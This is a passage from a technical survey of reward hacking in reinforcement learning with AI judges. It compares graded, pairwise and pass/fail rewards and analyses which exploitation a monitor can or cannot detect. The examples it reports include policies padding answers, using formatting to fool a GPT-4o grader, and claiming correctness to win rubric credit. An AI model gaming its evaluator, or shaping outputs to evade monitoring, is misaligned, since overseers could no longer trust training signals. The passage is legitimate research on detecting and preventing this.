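The researchers blame GRPO's division by $\sigma_r$, the standard deviation of the group's scores. This scales each update by $1/\sigma_r$, so the smaller the differences between scores, the more GRPO magnifies them. They call the result an "illusory advantage". HPSv2's scores had less spread than UnifiedReward's and led to reward hacking sooner, which fits this explanation, although the two judges also differ in other ways.

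Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a judge that compares two images at a time. It compares every pair in a group of $G$ images, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(i \text{ beats } j)$$

They also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates to separate the effect of ranking from that of the new judge. The table shows the results on two benchmarks that measure how well images match their descriptions. On UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the images against specific requirements, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human raters 83% of the time.

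| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Ranking the same judge's scores raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, only 12% of Pref-GRPO's total gain over raw scores. On GenEval, ranking accounted for 26% of the gain. Three measures of image quality not used in training also improved only slightly. The benefit is clearer in sample images, which drift towards darkness much less. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor. The samples support this for reward hacking, but most of the measured improvement came from the pairwise judge, which is a different model and also compares images instead of scoring them.

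Pref-GRPO argues that ranking avoids the amplification because win rates vary more within a group than raw scores do. This explanation is incomplete. The method divides the win rates by their own standard deviation, so the final advantages have the same overall spread as before. In the earlier example, ranking magnified the differences among the near-ties. Four images with almost identical scores get the same set of advantages as four very different ones, provided there are no exact ties.

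Ranking limits the advantage an outlier can get. In a group of eight, the size used in the experiments, the highest-ranked image always gets an advantage of 1.53. With raw scores, one image that scores far above seven similar ones can get as much as 2.65. If the policy learns reward hacking from occasional images with unusually high scores, ranking reinforces those images less. This would explain the smaller drift without any reduction in amplification, but the experiment did not test it.

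A judge that compares each pair separately may also handle near-ties better than win rates computed from scores. Suppose one of four images is clearly best and the judge chooses at random among the other three. The best image has a win rate of 1, and each of the others has an expected win rate of one third. On average, the judge therefore treats the three as equal, as a well-placed cutoff would, whereas win rates computed from a fixed set of scores always put them in a definite order. This advantage depends on the judge choosing randomly between similar images, because a consistent preference for darker images, for example, would also produce a definite order.

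Pref-GRPO also tolerated some random errors. When the researchers flipped 10% of the comparisons, its UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 with raw scores. They did not test systematic errors. Comparing all pairs took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for scoring each image once. With 16 images per group, these times rose to 22 and 5 seconds.

### Rounding a comparison with a reference answer

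*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) compared binary and continuous rewards from the same judge when training a language model to make conversation. The judge was WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters, adapted to assess empathy in dialogue. It chose the preferred response in 98% of test pairs, but the responses of a policy trained on its raw scores quickly grew to the maximum permitted length. The preferred answers in the judge's training data were usually longer.

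The researchers then gave the judge a good reference answer to each prompt and set the reward to the probability that the policy's response was better. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples, compared with about 3,000 when raw scores were the reward. A binary reward for beating the reference delayed hacking further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a binary reward is harder to exploit than a continuous one and closer to how people judge, since people find it easier to choose between two answers than to state a probability.

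A simpler reason that binary rewards delay reward hacking is that a response that already beats the reference earns no extra reward for further padding or improvement. When every response in a group beats the reference, the group stops affecting the policy, so slower training could explain part of the delay. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to compare response quality at the same KL divergence, but they instead identified reward hacking from the curves of reward and response length. In these experiments, binary rewards delayed reward hacking but were not shown to prevent it.

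Other results in *Echo-N1* show that binary rewards do not always prevent reward hacking. A separate judge decided whether a reply sounded human, and the policy received a binary reward for passing. One version of this judge saw only the reply, not the conversation before it. It correctly classified 91% of test replies and 91% of a set of difficult examples collected from earlier reward hacking. The policy trained on it still learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, because the judge could not check them against the conversation. A version that saw the conversation worked better in training, although it classified only 31% of the difficult examples correctly.

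### Capping high scores without rounding them

The probability of beating a reference, which served as the continuous reward in *Echo-N1*, is itself a compromise between raw scores and binary rewards. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, study it under the name Preference As Reward (PAR). The reference is a response from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the reward is

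$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the judge's scores for the new response and the reference. A response with the same score as the reference gets 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises the reward to 0.88, a lead of 4 to 0.98 and a lead of 8 to 0.9997. A higher score always earns a higher reward, so PAR keeps the judge's full ranking, but very high scores bring almost no extra benefit.

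The argument for a cap is that the judge is less reliable at high scores. Fu and colleagues compared the judge's implied preferences with those of a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, and found that the two agreed well up to a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, a higher score was a much weaker sign of a better response. PAR weakens the incentive to score higher in this range.

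They first tested PAR on Gemma 2 2B with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. With raw scores, the policy's reward rose while its responses became useless. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads". After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its responses to those of the starting model only 0.1% of the time, after adjusting for length. With PAR, the figure was 70.8%. Rescaling rewards using the lowest and highest scores seen so far reached 67.0%. During a second pass, performance remained stable with PAR but deteriorated with rescaling and with an average of several reward models.

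Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average resulted in a win rate of 0%, probably because the permitted range rises with the policy's scores and so never sets a lasting limit. A fixed ceiling and a stronger KL penalty both reduced reward hacking.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic must predict to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At their setting of $\gamma = 0.999$, this limit is one million, so the theorem is weak evidence about actual training. The measured critic losses, which were smaller and steadier with PAR, are better evidence.

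On a dataset of helpful dialogues, PAR prevented severe failures under PPO for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen3 4B did not collapse even with raw scores. PAR did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, which makes it easier to choose a good stopping point. DPO often did as well as PAR or better.

The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama's win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% as its reward kept rising. With PAR, it fell only to about 62%. DPO reached 74%. Qwen's final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

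Group normalization may be another reason for the weaker effect. Suppose four responses lead the reference by 4, 4.1, 4.2 and 5 points. PAR compresses their rewards into a range of about 0.01, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which largely restores the differences. The advantages are −0.93, −0.55, −0.19 and 1.67, close to the −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70 from raw scores. PAR has a larger effect when the leads differ widely. For leads of 0, 1, 2 and 10 points, the raw scores give the same advantages as in the first example, but PAR lowers the top one from 1.70 to 1.19. Under GRPO, PAR therefore reduces the advantage of a response that scores far above the rest of its group, but has little effect once all the responses have similarly inflated scores.

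## Pass/fail rewards from a judge

A pass/fail reward ignores a group in which every response has a similarly inflated score, because they all pass. In a mixed group, where a fraction $q$ passes, GRPO gives the responses these advantages:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

In a group of eight, a response that passes alone gets 2.65, while a response that passes along with six others gets 0.38.

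With a pass/fail reward, a judge's bias toward a style matters only when it changes the verdict. The earlier judge adds 0.3 points for a bulleted list, and its scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the pass mark is 6, a response that deserves an 8 almost always passes with or without a list, and one that deserves a 4 almost always fails. But a list raises the pass rate of a response that deserves exactly 6 from 50% to 73%. Over many samples, training still rewards the list, though only near the cutoff. With a graded reward, the list adds 0.3 points at every level of quality.

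A pass/fail reward also limits how far the optimal policy moves in reinforcement learning, much as it does in best-of-n. The optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Even with a very weak penalty, its KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\ln(1/q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the original policy's pass rate. For a pass rate of 5%, that is 3.0 nats. Real training only approximates this optimum, and nothing except the KL penalty discourages drift among the passing responses.

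### A reward for answers without errors

The best evidence that a pass/fail judge can resist exploitation comes from work on factual errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user prompts that call for facts. Before training, they stored up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picked the eight passages most relevant to the policy's response, and a judge, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole response with them. The reward was 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They call this binary retrieval-augmented reward.

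They compared it with VeriScore, a graded reward that splits a response into separate claims and measures the share that retrieved documents support. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and one is false. Its VeriScore is 0.95, and adding 20 safe, trivial claims raises this to 0.975. The binary reward stays at 0 until the false claim is gone, so padding doesn't raise it.

The table shows the percentage of false claims in long answers, the percentage of wrong answers to short questions, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests on which GPT-4.1 compares responses. Each of the first two figures is an average over two datasets. The DPO pairs came from VeriScore ratings, and the "quality rating" is an AI judge's 0–10 score for overall quality.

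| Training | 8B: false claims | 8B: wrong answers | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: false claims | 4B: wrong answers | 4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

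The binary reward reduced errors the most for both models and did little harm elsewhere. For the 8B model, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 1.4% in relative terms with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore, even though the team stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 to limit the damage. The policy trained on VeriScore learned to add irrelevant facts and trivially true general statements. The 4B model's win rate fell by only about 8% with VeriScore.

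The policy trained on the binary reward mostly dropped wrong claims. In biographies, the 8B model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Models other than the training judge checked the claims, so the improvement probably didn't come only from exploiting that judge's errors.

On short questions, the binary reward gives full marks for "I don't know" because it contradicts nothing. After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55% of the questions in one dataset, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. VeriScore can't credit "I don't know" because it contains no claims. Part of the gap on short questions therefore probably comes from how the two rewards treat abstaining, and has little to do with how many values each can take.

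### How far the comparison isolates binarizing

For VeriScore, Qwen3-32B checked whether four short passages supported each claim, while for the binary reward it looked for contradictions between the whole response and eight longer passages. So a true claim that the documents don't mention lowers the VeriScore but passes the binary check.

Chen and colleagues ran three further versions to separate the effects of these differences. In one, they binarized VeriScore with a cutoff of 0.5. The policy still became less useful, so rounding a graded score did not prevent the problem by itself. In another, they kept a graded score but based it on the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The policy then produced statements that were correct but less relevant.

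The third version comes closest to isolating the effect of making the reward binary. The same judge read the same kind of evidence under nearly the same instructions, but gave a rating from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. The rating still differed from the pass/fail reward in more than coarseness, because it expressed how confident the judge was that the response contained no error. Rounding those ratings to pass or fail would have been a cleaner test.

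The strictness of the passing standard may matter as much as the reward being binary. With a cutoff of 0.5, VeriScore passes a response even if nearly half its claims lack support, while the retrieval-augmented reward fails a response for one contradiction. The ablations did not include a VeriScore run with a cutoff of 1, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from strictness.

The policy could also exploit the binary reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, one version learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Shorter answers are more likely to pass because a single wrong claim fails the whole answer. If each claim is independently correct with probability 0.9, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time and one with 20 claims only 12%. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented the problem.

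### Many yes/no questions in place of one score

Another way to use binary judgments is to make each question narrower. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLBFF*, short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They had DeepSeek V3 extract principles such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability" from people's written comments on model responses, each with a verdict of yes, no or partially. They dropped the 14% marked "partially" and kept only principles that all three annotators had raised in similar words. This left about 33,000 examples covering 1,414 different principles.

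A 70-billion-parameter reward model then learned to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward itself is graded:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A response earns 2.2 if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, and 6.9 if it gives 99.9%. The labels are binary, but a policy can keep raising its reward by making the judge more certain, so this method doesn't remove the pressure to score higher above a cutoff.

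Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that pass/fail rewards reduce reward hacking in a different way, because a judge that assesses one named principle should give less credit for length or flattery. They tested reward models on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs put the worse response in the more elaborate style. Their model ranked 80.5% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64.2% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same prompts and responses. On easy pairs, where style favours the better response, the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.2% and theirs 85.5%, which would be expected if the Bradley-Terry model relied more on style.

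A model trained on yes/no labels for helpfulness alone scored 72.2% on the hard pairs. The binary labels may therefore account for about half the gain and the narrower principles for the rest, although the two sets of labels also came from different annotations. Reinforcement learning with the method raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard from 44.0 to 55.6, but the researchers did not track a separate gold reward during training. The evidence on reward hacking comes only from fixed pairs of responses.

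### Quality above the cutoff

A pass/fail reward gives a model no incentive to improve beyond the cutoff. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, using a task without a judge. A model had to draw a box around an object in a photograph and was scored on its overlap with the correct box, defined as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers trained one version with overlap as the reward and two with pass/fail rewards, at overlap cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75. Their training method gives extra weight to rare, high rewards. With binary rewards it reduces to an earlier method, MaxRL. They used MaxRL for the pass/fail versions, so the runs differed only in the reward.

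The table shows the approximate share of test images on which the overlap exceeded each level.

| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Graded overlap | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each pass/fail version matched the graded one up to its own cutoff and did worse beyond it. Drawing more samples per image during training didn't help, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one received the same reward.

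The overlap is an exact measure of quality, so the model had no errors to exploit and finer scores could only help. With a fallible judge, how much a pass/fail cutoff hurts depends on whether scores above it still track quality. The scores of the judge that Fu and colleagues tested became unreliable at a lead of 1.4 points, so a cutoff there would have discarded much less useful information than a cutoff of 0.5 did here.

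### When formatting changes the verdict

Pass/fail rewards offer little protection if a change of style is enough to turn a fail into a pass. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found such a case by accident while training four models on four mixtures of tasks. For factual questions, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The reward was 1 for "correct" and 0 for everything else.

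Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, which trained a Qwen3-4B model only on factual questions, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate benchmark jumped from about 5% to about 95%, starting around step 400. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer. Of the responses marked correct, 85% did not contain it.

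The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. To test whether formatting alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat the original model's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge graded the trained model's responses five times with almost the same result each time, so its bias was consistent and averaging its verdicts would not have removed it.

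Su then replaced the long grading prompt with five lines asking whether two answers mean the same thing, and saw no reward hacking in many later runs. Both prompts gave a binary reward, so a binary reward was not enough to prevent the hacking and does not explain why it stopped. The shorter prompt may have helped, but the hacking had appeared in only one run, so its later absence is weak evidence of that.

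### Yes/no criteria in rubrics

Rubrics bring back partial credit by adding up yes/no verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with one of two judges. In a test before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, measured against a panel of three stronger models. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly passed 4.8% and 5.5%.

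Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept its gain.

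About a third of the false passes involved criteria with several requirements, only some of which the response met. For example, a criterion might require a response to state both that the Sun lights half the Moon and that our viewing angle changes. Under the grading instructions, the judge should have failed a response that covered only one point, but it often passed such responses. A judge that could award half marks might have made a smaller error. Splitting the criterion in two would also help, and would keep the verdicts binary. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with graded verdicts, so their results don't show whether graded verdicts would have slowed exploitation.

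A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including content, and less than 9% penalized errors or other faults. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger medical judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

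The retrieval-augmented reward had the opposite effect. It penalizes any error and gives nothing for coverage, which encouraged the policy to write too little. With the rubrics, the policy wrote too much because each extra point was rewarded and errors were penalized only lightly. Although all the verdicts were binary, the judge's criteria determined the form of exploitation in both cases.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with an 8-billion-parameter model. On a medical benchmark, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. To counter this, they left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical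 benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science benchmark. Peak scores hardly changed, which suggests that the method mainly slowed the later decline.

### Where to put the cutoff

With a lenient cutoff, quality can fall across most of its range without lowering the reward, as the localization results show. A strict cutoff can leave the policy with nothing to learn from, because a group of responses with identical verdicts provides no training signal. If half of a policy's responses pass, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical verdicts, but the share rises to 66% at a pass rate of 5% and 92% at a pass rate of 1%. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends supervised training first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

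A stricter standard can also increase the share of passes that are mistakes. Suppose a judge passes every response that meets the standard, but also 10% of those that don't. If half the responses meet the standard, 9% of passes are false. If a stricter standard lowers that half to 5% and the judge's error rate stays the same, 66% of passes are false. Each false pass earns the full reward, and it gets a larger advantage when the rest of the group fails. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that policies exploited accept/reject judges only on hard questions, where a wrongly accepted answer gets about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy ones.

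A strict cutoff can still be worth the risk if partial credit rewards the wrong behaviour. In another experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a model rewrote slow programs to make them faster. Its reward was the speedup, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learned to copy the original program, which reliably earned a reward of about 1. A cutoff just above 1 would have reduced the reward for copying to 0. But only 2.1% of the untrained model's attempts were both correct and faster, so if all the programs were equally hard, about 71% of groups of 16 would have contained no passing attempt.

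One compromise is to raise the cutoff as the policy improves, which keeps the pass rate away from both extremes. Reward clustering does something similar within each group by placing boundaries where the judge's scores separate clearly. Both approaches need graded scores from the judge, even if training uses only the verdicts. Keeping those scores also helps with monitoring because, as *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out, a change that stretches them around the cutoff leaves every verdict the same.

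## Which score changes a pass/fail record cannot show

How likely a policy is to exploit a judge is separate from how easily developers can notice it. Lyu and colleagues studied the likelihood by predicting, before training, which loophole a policy would exploit first. They based their predictions on how often the untrained policy already used each loophole and how often the judge wrongly accepted the result. To check the predictions, they needed a separate program with access to the correct answers, because the judge gives the same verdict to a successful exploit and a correct answer.

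Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an extreme example of a high pass rate with few correct answers. They trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The program that awarded the pass/fail reward checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After training, the model passed on 99.4% of test prompts but gave a fully correct answer on only 2.2%. A model that had mastered the task would have had about the same pass rate.

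They also prove a general limit for a checker that accepts every correct response and perhaps some wrong ones. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so the prompts, responses, verdicts and model weights would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were wrong. No monitor can tell the two cases apart from that record alone. A reader who knows the subject can, but only by using knowledge from outside the record. A judge's graded scores add information only if developers know how the scores relate to quality.

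### Stretching scores around the cutoff

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole works out what graded scores can add. In his model, a judge has a hidden score for each criterion and passes a response if the score is above a cutoff $\tau$. A stretch by a factor $d$ moves every score $s$ to

$$s' = \tau + d\,(s - \tau)$$

With a cutoff of 0.6 and $d = 2$, each score's distance from the cutoff doubles, so 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.7 becomes 0.8. The first response still fails and the second still passes. A factor below 1 moves scores towards the cutoff, also without changing any verdict.

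A second cutoff at 0.45 would let the judge grade a criterion as not met, partly met or fully met. The failing response would then drop from "partly met" to "not met", so the record would show that its score changed. The passing response would stay at "fully met", and its move from 0.7 to 0.8 would remain hidden. Logging the average score would not have revealed either change, because the average is 0.6 both before and after.

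### Why a second cutoff fixes the scale

Cole's main theorem assumes that the scores on all criteria follow a joint normal distribution. Let $\mu$ be the vector of mean scores, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $\tau$ the vector of cutoffs, and mark the values after a change in the policy with a dagger. If every criterion is pass/fail, the two policies produce the same distribution of verdicts, including how often any set of criteria passes together, exactly when

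$$\mu^\dagger - \tau = D(\mu - \tau), \qquad \Sigma^\dagger = D\Sigma D$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive stretch factor $d_j$ for each criterion. If criterion $j$ has three or more grades and its cutoffs stay fixed, $d_j$ must be 1, because any change in the mean or spread of its scores changes the distribution of grades. If a criterion is pass/fail, the record cannot show its stretch factor, even when every other criterion in the rubric is graded.

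The pass rate on a single criterion is $\Phi\big((\mu-\tau)/\sigma\big)$, which depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 pass 16% of the time, and so do scores with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second cutoff at 0.45 distinguishes the two cases, because 53% of responses fall between the cutoffs and get the middle grade in the first case, compared with 24% in the second.

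Those shares are enough to recover the scale. In the second case, they correspond to cutoffs 0.25 and 1 standard deviations above the mean. The cutoffs are 0.15 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, and the mean is 0.4. For two criteria, the share of responses that pass both also determines the correlation between their scores, which stretching the scores does not change.

This calculation fails if the judge's standards move. Suppose the scores stretch as before while the judge becomes more lenient about "partly met", so that the lower cutoff falls from 0.45 to 0.3. The shares of all three grades then stay the same. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they compare groups. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) notes that answer categories alone do not determine the mean and spread of the underlying variable.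 One remedy it gives is to set one group's spread to 1 and measure the others against it. Cole sets the scale from 8,192 responses early in training and then keeps the estimated cutoffs fixed.

If the scores are not normally distributed, a third grade still exposes some changes, but any rearrangement within a grade can stay hidden.

### A shift that looks like improvement on every scale

Some changes would stay hidden even if the judge reported exact scores. Cole writes the score of response $i$ on criterion $j$ as

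$$S_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is a quality that all the criteria share, $\lambda_j$ is the strength of criterion $j$'s link to it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Suppose presentation has a link of 0.8 and soundness a link of 0.4. A real improvement of 0.5 in overall quality raises the two average scores by 0.4 and 0.2. If the policy instead learns a confident style that adds 0.4 to the judge's presentation score and 0.2 to its soundness score, the scores have the same distribution. More samples or finer grades can't separate the two explanations.

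Cole proves that a shift that adds the same amounts to every response's scores is indistinguishable from improvement only when those amounts are exactly proportional to the links. A style that raised presentation by 0.4 and left soundness unchanged would break this proportionality. A real improvement in presentation alone would also break it, so a break is a reason to inspect the responses, not proof of exploitation.

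Judges show a halo effect, in which one general impression influences the scores for separate traits, and this could produce a roughly proportional shift. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay scoring as the correlation that remains between trait scores after accounting for essay quality. The average was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. A policy that learned to make a good general impression could therefore raise its scores on several criteria at once. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates depend heavily on calibration. The same human raters showed a halo of 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

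Real rubrics may also measure more than one underlying quality. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria and interprets them as a sign of two or three underlying factors. A monitor would then have to accept several patterns of improvement as genuine, and exploitation that matched any combination of them could go undetected.

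The problem becomes more serious if developers reward the shared quality itself. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats pass/fail verdicts like answers on an exam, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong from weak students. The reward is the level of quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts. With this reward, the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary rubric rewards. A style that lifted every criterion in proportion would raise both the reward and the share of criteria met, so this result doesn't rule out such a style.

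### Tests with trained policies

Cole tested the theory on responses from Qwen3-4B models trained with GRPO on MATH, SciBench (university-level science problems) and HealthBench (a medical benchmark). A fixed 27-billion-parameter judge graded each response on seven criteria, or four for HealthBench, marking each one as not met, partly met or fully met. Converting these grades to pass/fail merged the lower two. About 17% of the grades on MATH and SciBench were "partly met", so the conversion discarded a distinction the judge used fairly often.

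Cole fitted the model to early responses, then stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches (seven criteria on two datasets) changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, but all of them changed the distribution of grades when there were three grades. Restoring the original distribution would require changing the grades of between 2% and 11% of responses, depending on the stretch. With 1,024 responses, the number in a single training step, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

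That figure is an upper limit, because the test used both exact distributions, which a real monitor would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial. By definition, a pass/fail record cannot show a stretch, so the useful finding is that a third grade would expose a moderate one with a realistic amount of data.

The model fit the data only partly. On MATH and SciBench, it predicted changes in the share of each grade during training much better than a baseline that assumed no change. Its error on MATH was still about nine times what sampling noise would produce. The estimated cutoffs also drifted several times more than noise can explain, although the theorem requires them to stay fixed. On HealthBench, the no-change baseline predicted better than the model. Cole suggests that medical answers may improve on individual criteria rather than on one shared quality.

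To illustrate a difference that would still go undetected, Cole constructed two hypothetical policies for MATH whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Their rewards were equal, and each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades had the same probability under both. When he changed one policy slightly so that the two no longer matched exactly, the test detected the difference 94% of the time.

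Training didn't produce such a match. In ten runs, Cole rewarded presentation and penalized soundness, and all ten departed visibly from the pattern of shared improvement. Four searches through existing responses also found no invisible exploit. In one, a reweighted selection of responses raised the reward by 3.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, but the change showed too clearly in the grades to count as invisible, and the search required an accuracy loss of five points. Selecting responses for presentation alone raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The searches covered limited pools of responses, so longer or stronger training might still produce an invisible exploit.

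### Recording grades without rewarding them

Cole recommends recording at least three grades and rewarding them as 0, 0.5 and 1. The evidence supports only the recording, because the theorem is about what a monitor can infer from grades. Cole did not train one policy on binary rewards and another on three-grade rewards to compare how much each exploited the judge.

A pass/fail reward hides a pure stretch but does not encourage it, because a stretch changes no verdict and so earns the policy nothing. The policy may still drift in that direction by accident or as a side effect of something else it learns.

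Rewarding the middle grade lets the policy gain from partly meeting a criterion. If three of four responses fail a criterion completely and the fourth partly meets it, a pass/fail reward gives the group no training signal. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, GRPO gives the fourth response an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had fully met the criterion. This helps if partial success is a step towards full success, but if the judge awards "partly met" too easily, the policy has a new and easier target.

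Experiments on factual questions show that a middle reward for declining to answer can help or do harm. *TruthRL* (2025) found that models trained with binary rewards soon almost stopped declining, while three-valued rewards preserved the behavior. In *KARL* (2026), fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led the policy to decline too often early in training, and it never recovered. These results bear only indirectly on the overoptimization of AI judges, because declining to answer does not exploit a judge's errors.

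*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared binary and graded rewards from the same judge more directly, in a short pilot on mathematics and programming. On average, the binary verdict improved accuracy the least, by 7.3 percentage points, and the logarithm of the judge's probability improved it the most. Each version had only one run, and the pilot did not measure exploitation.

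Developers could instead reward the binary verdict and record the full score. Those who use reward clustering already have graded scores to log. Ramasubramanian and colleagues came close to this in their box-drawing experiment, but the full score they measured was true quality, not a judge's opinion. No published experiment appears to have rewarded a fallible judge's verdict, logged the same judge's graded score and tested whether exploitation showed up in the graded scores but not in the pass rate.

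A log from the same judge may be of limited help. When Yang and colleagues left about half the criteria out of the reward on science questions, the training judge's score on the full rubric averaged 95.7% late in training, while a stronger judge's score on new questions fell 16.4 points from its peak. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a policy whose responses earned rubric credit by claiming to be correct. At one point in training, all eight responses to a prompt received full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the score could not distinguish between them. Regrading with a prompt that required supporting quotations lowered the scores.

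Both logs contained more detail than a single pass/fail verdict, but they shared the training judge's errors. A second source of evidence can reveal more, even if it is binary. For agents that operate a computer, *SeekJudge* (2026) recorded a rule-based pass/fail check alongside the judge's verdict used as the reward. With one judge, the rewarded pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the rule-based rate rose by only 5.1. With another, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. In *VeriGate* (2026), the reward was a graded score for reasoning steps, and final correctness was tracked but not rewarded. The graded score rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise argues that agreement among a judge's own criteria can't show where the judge errs, and that finding those errors requires comparison with correct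 labels.

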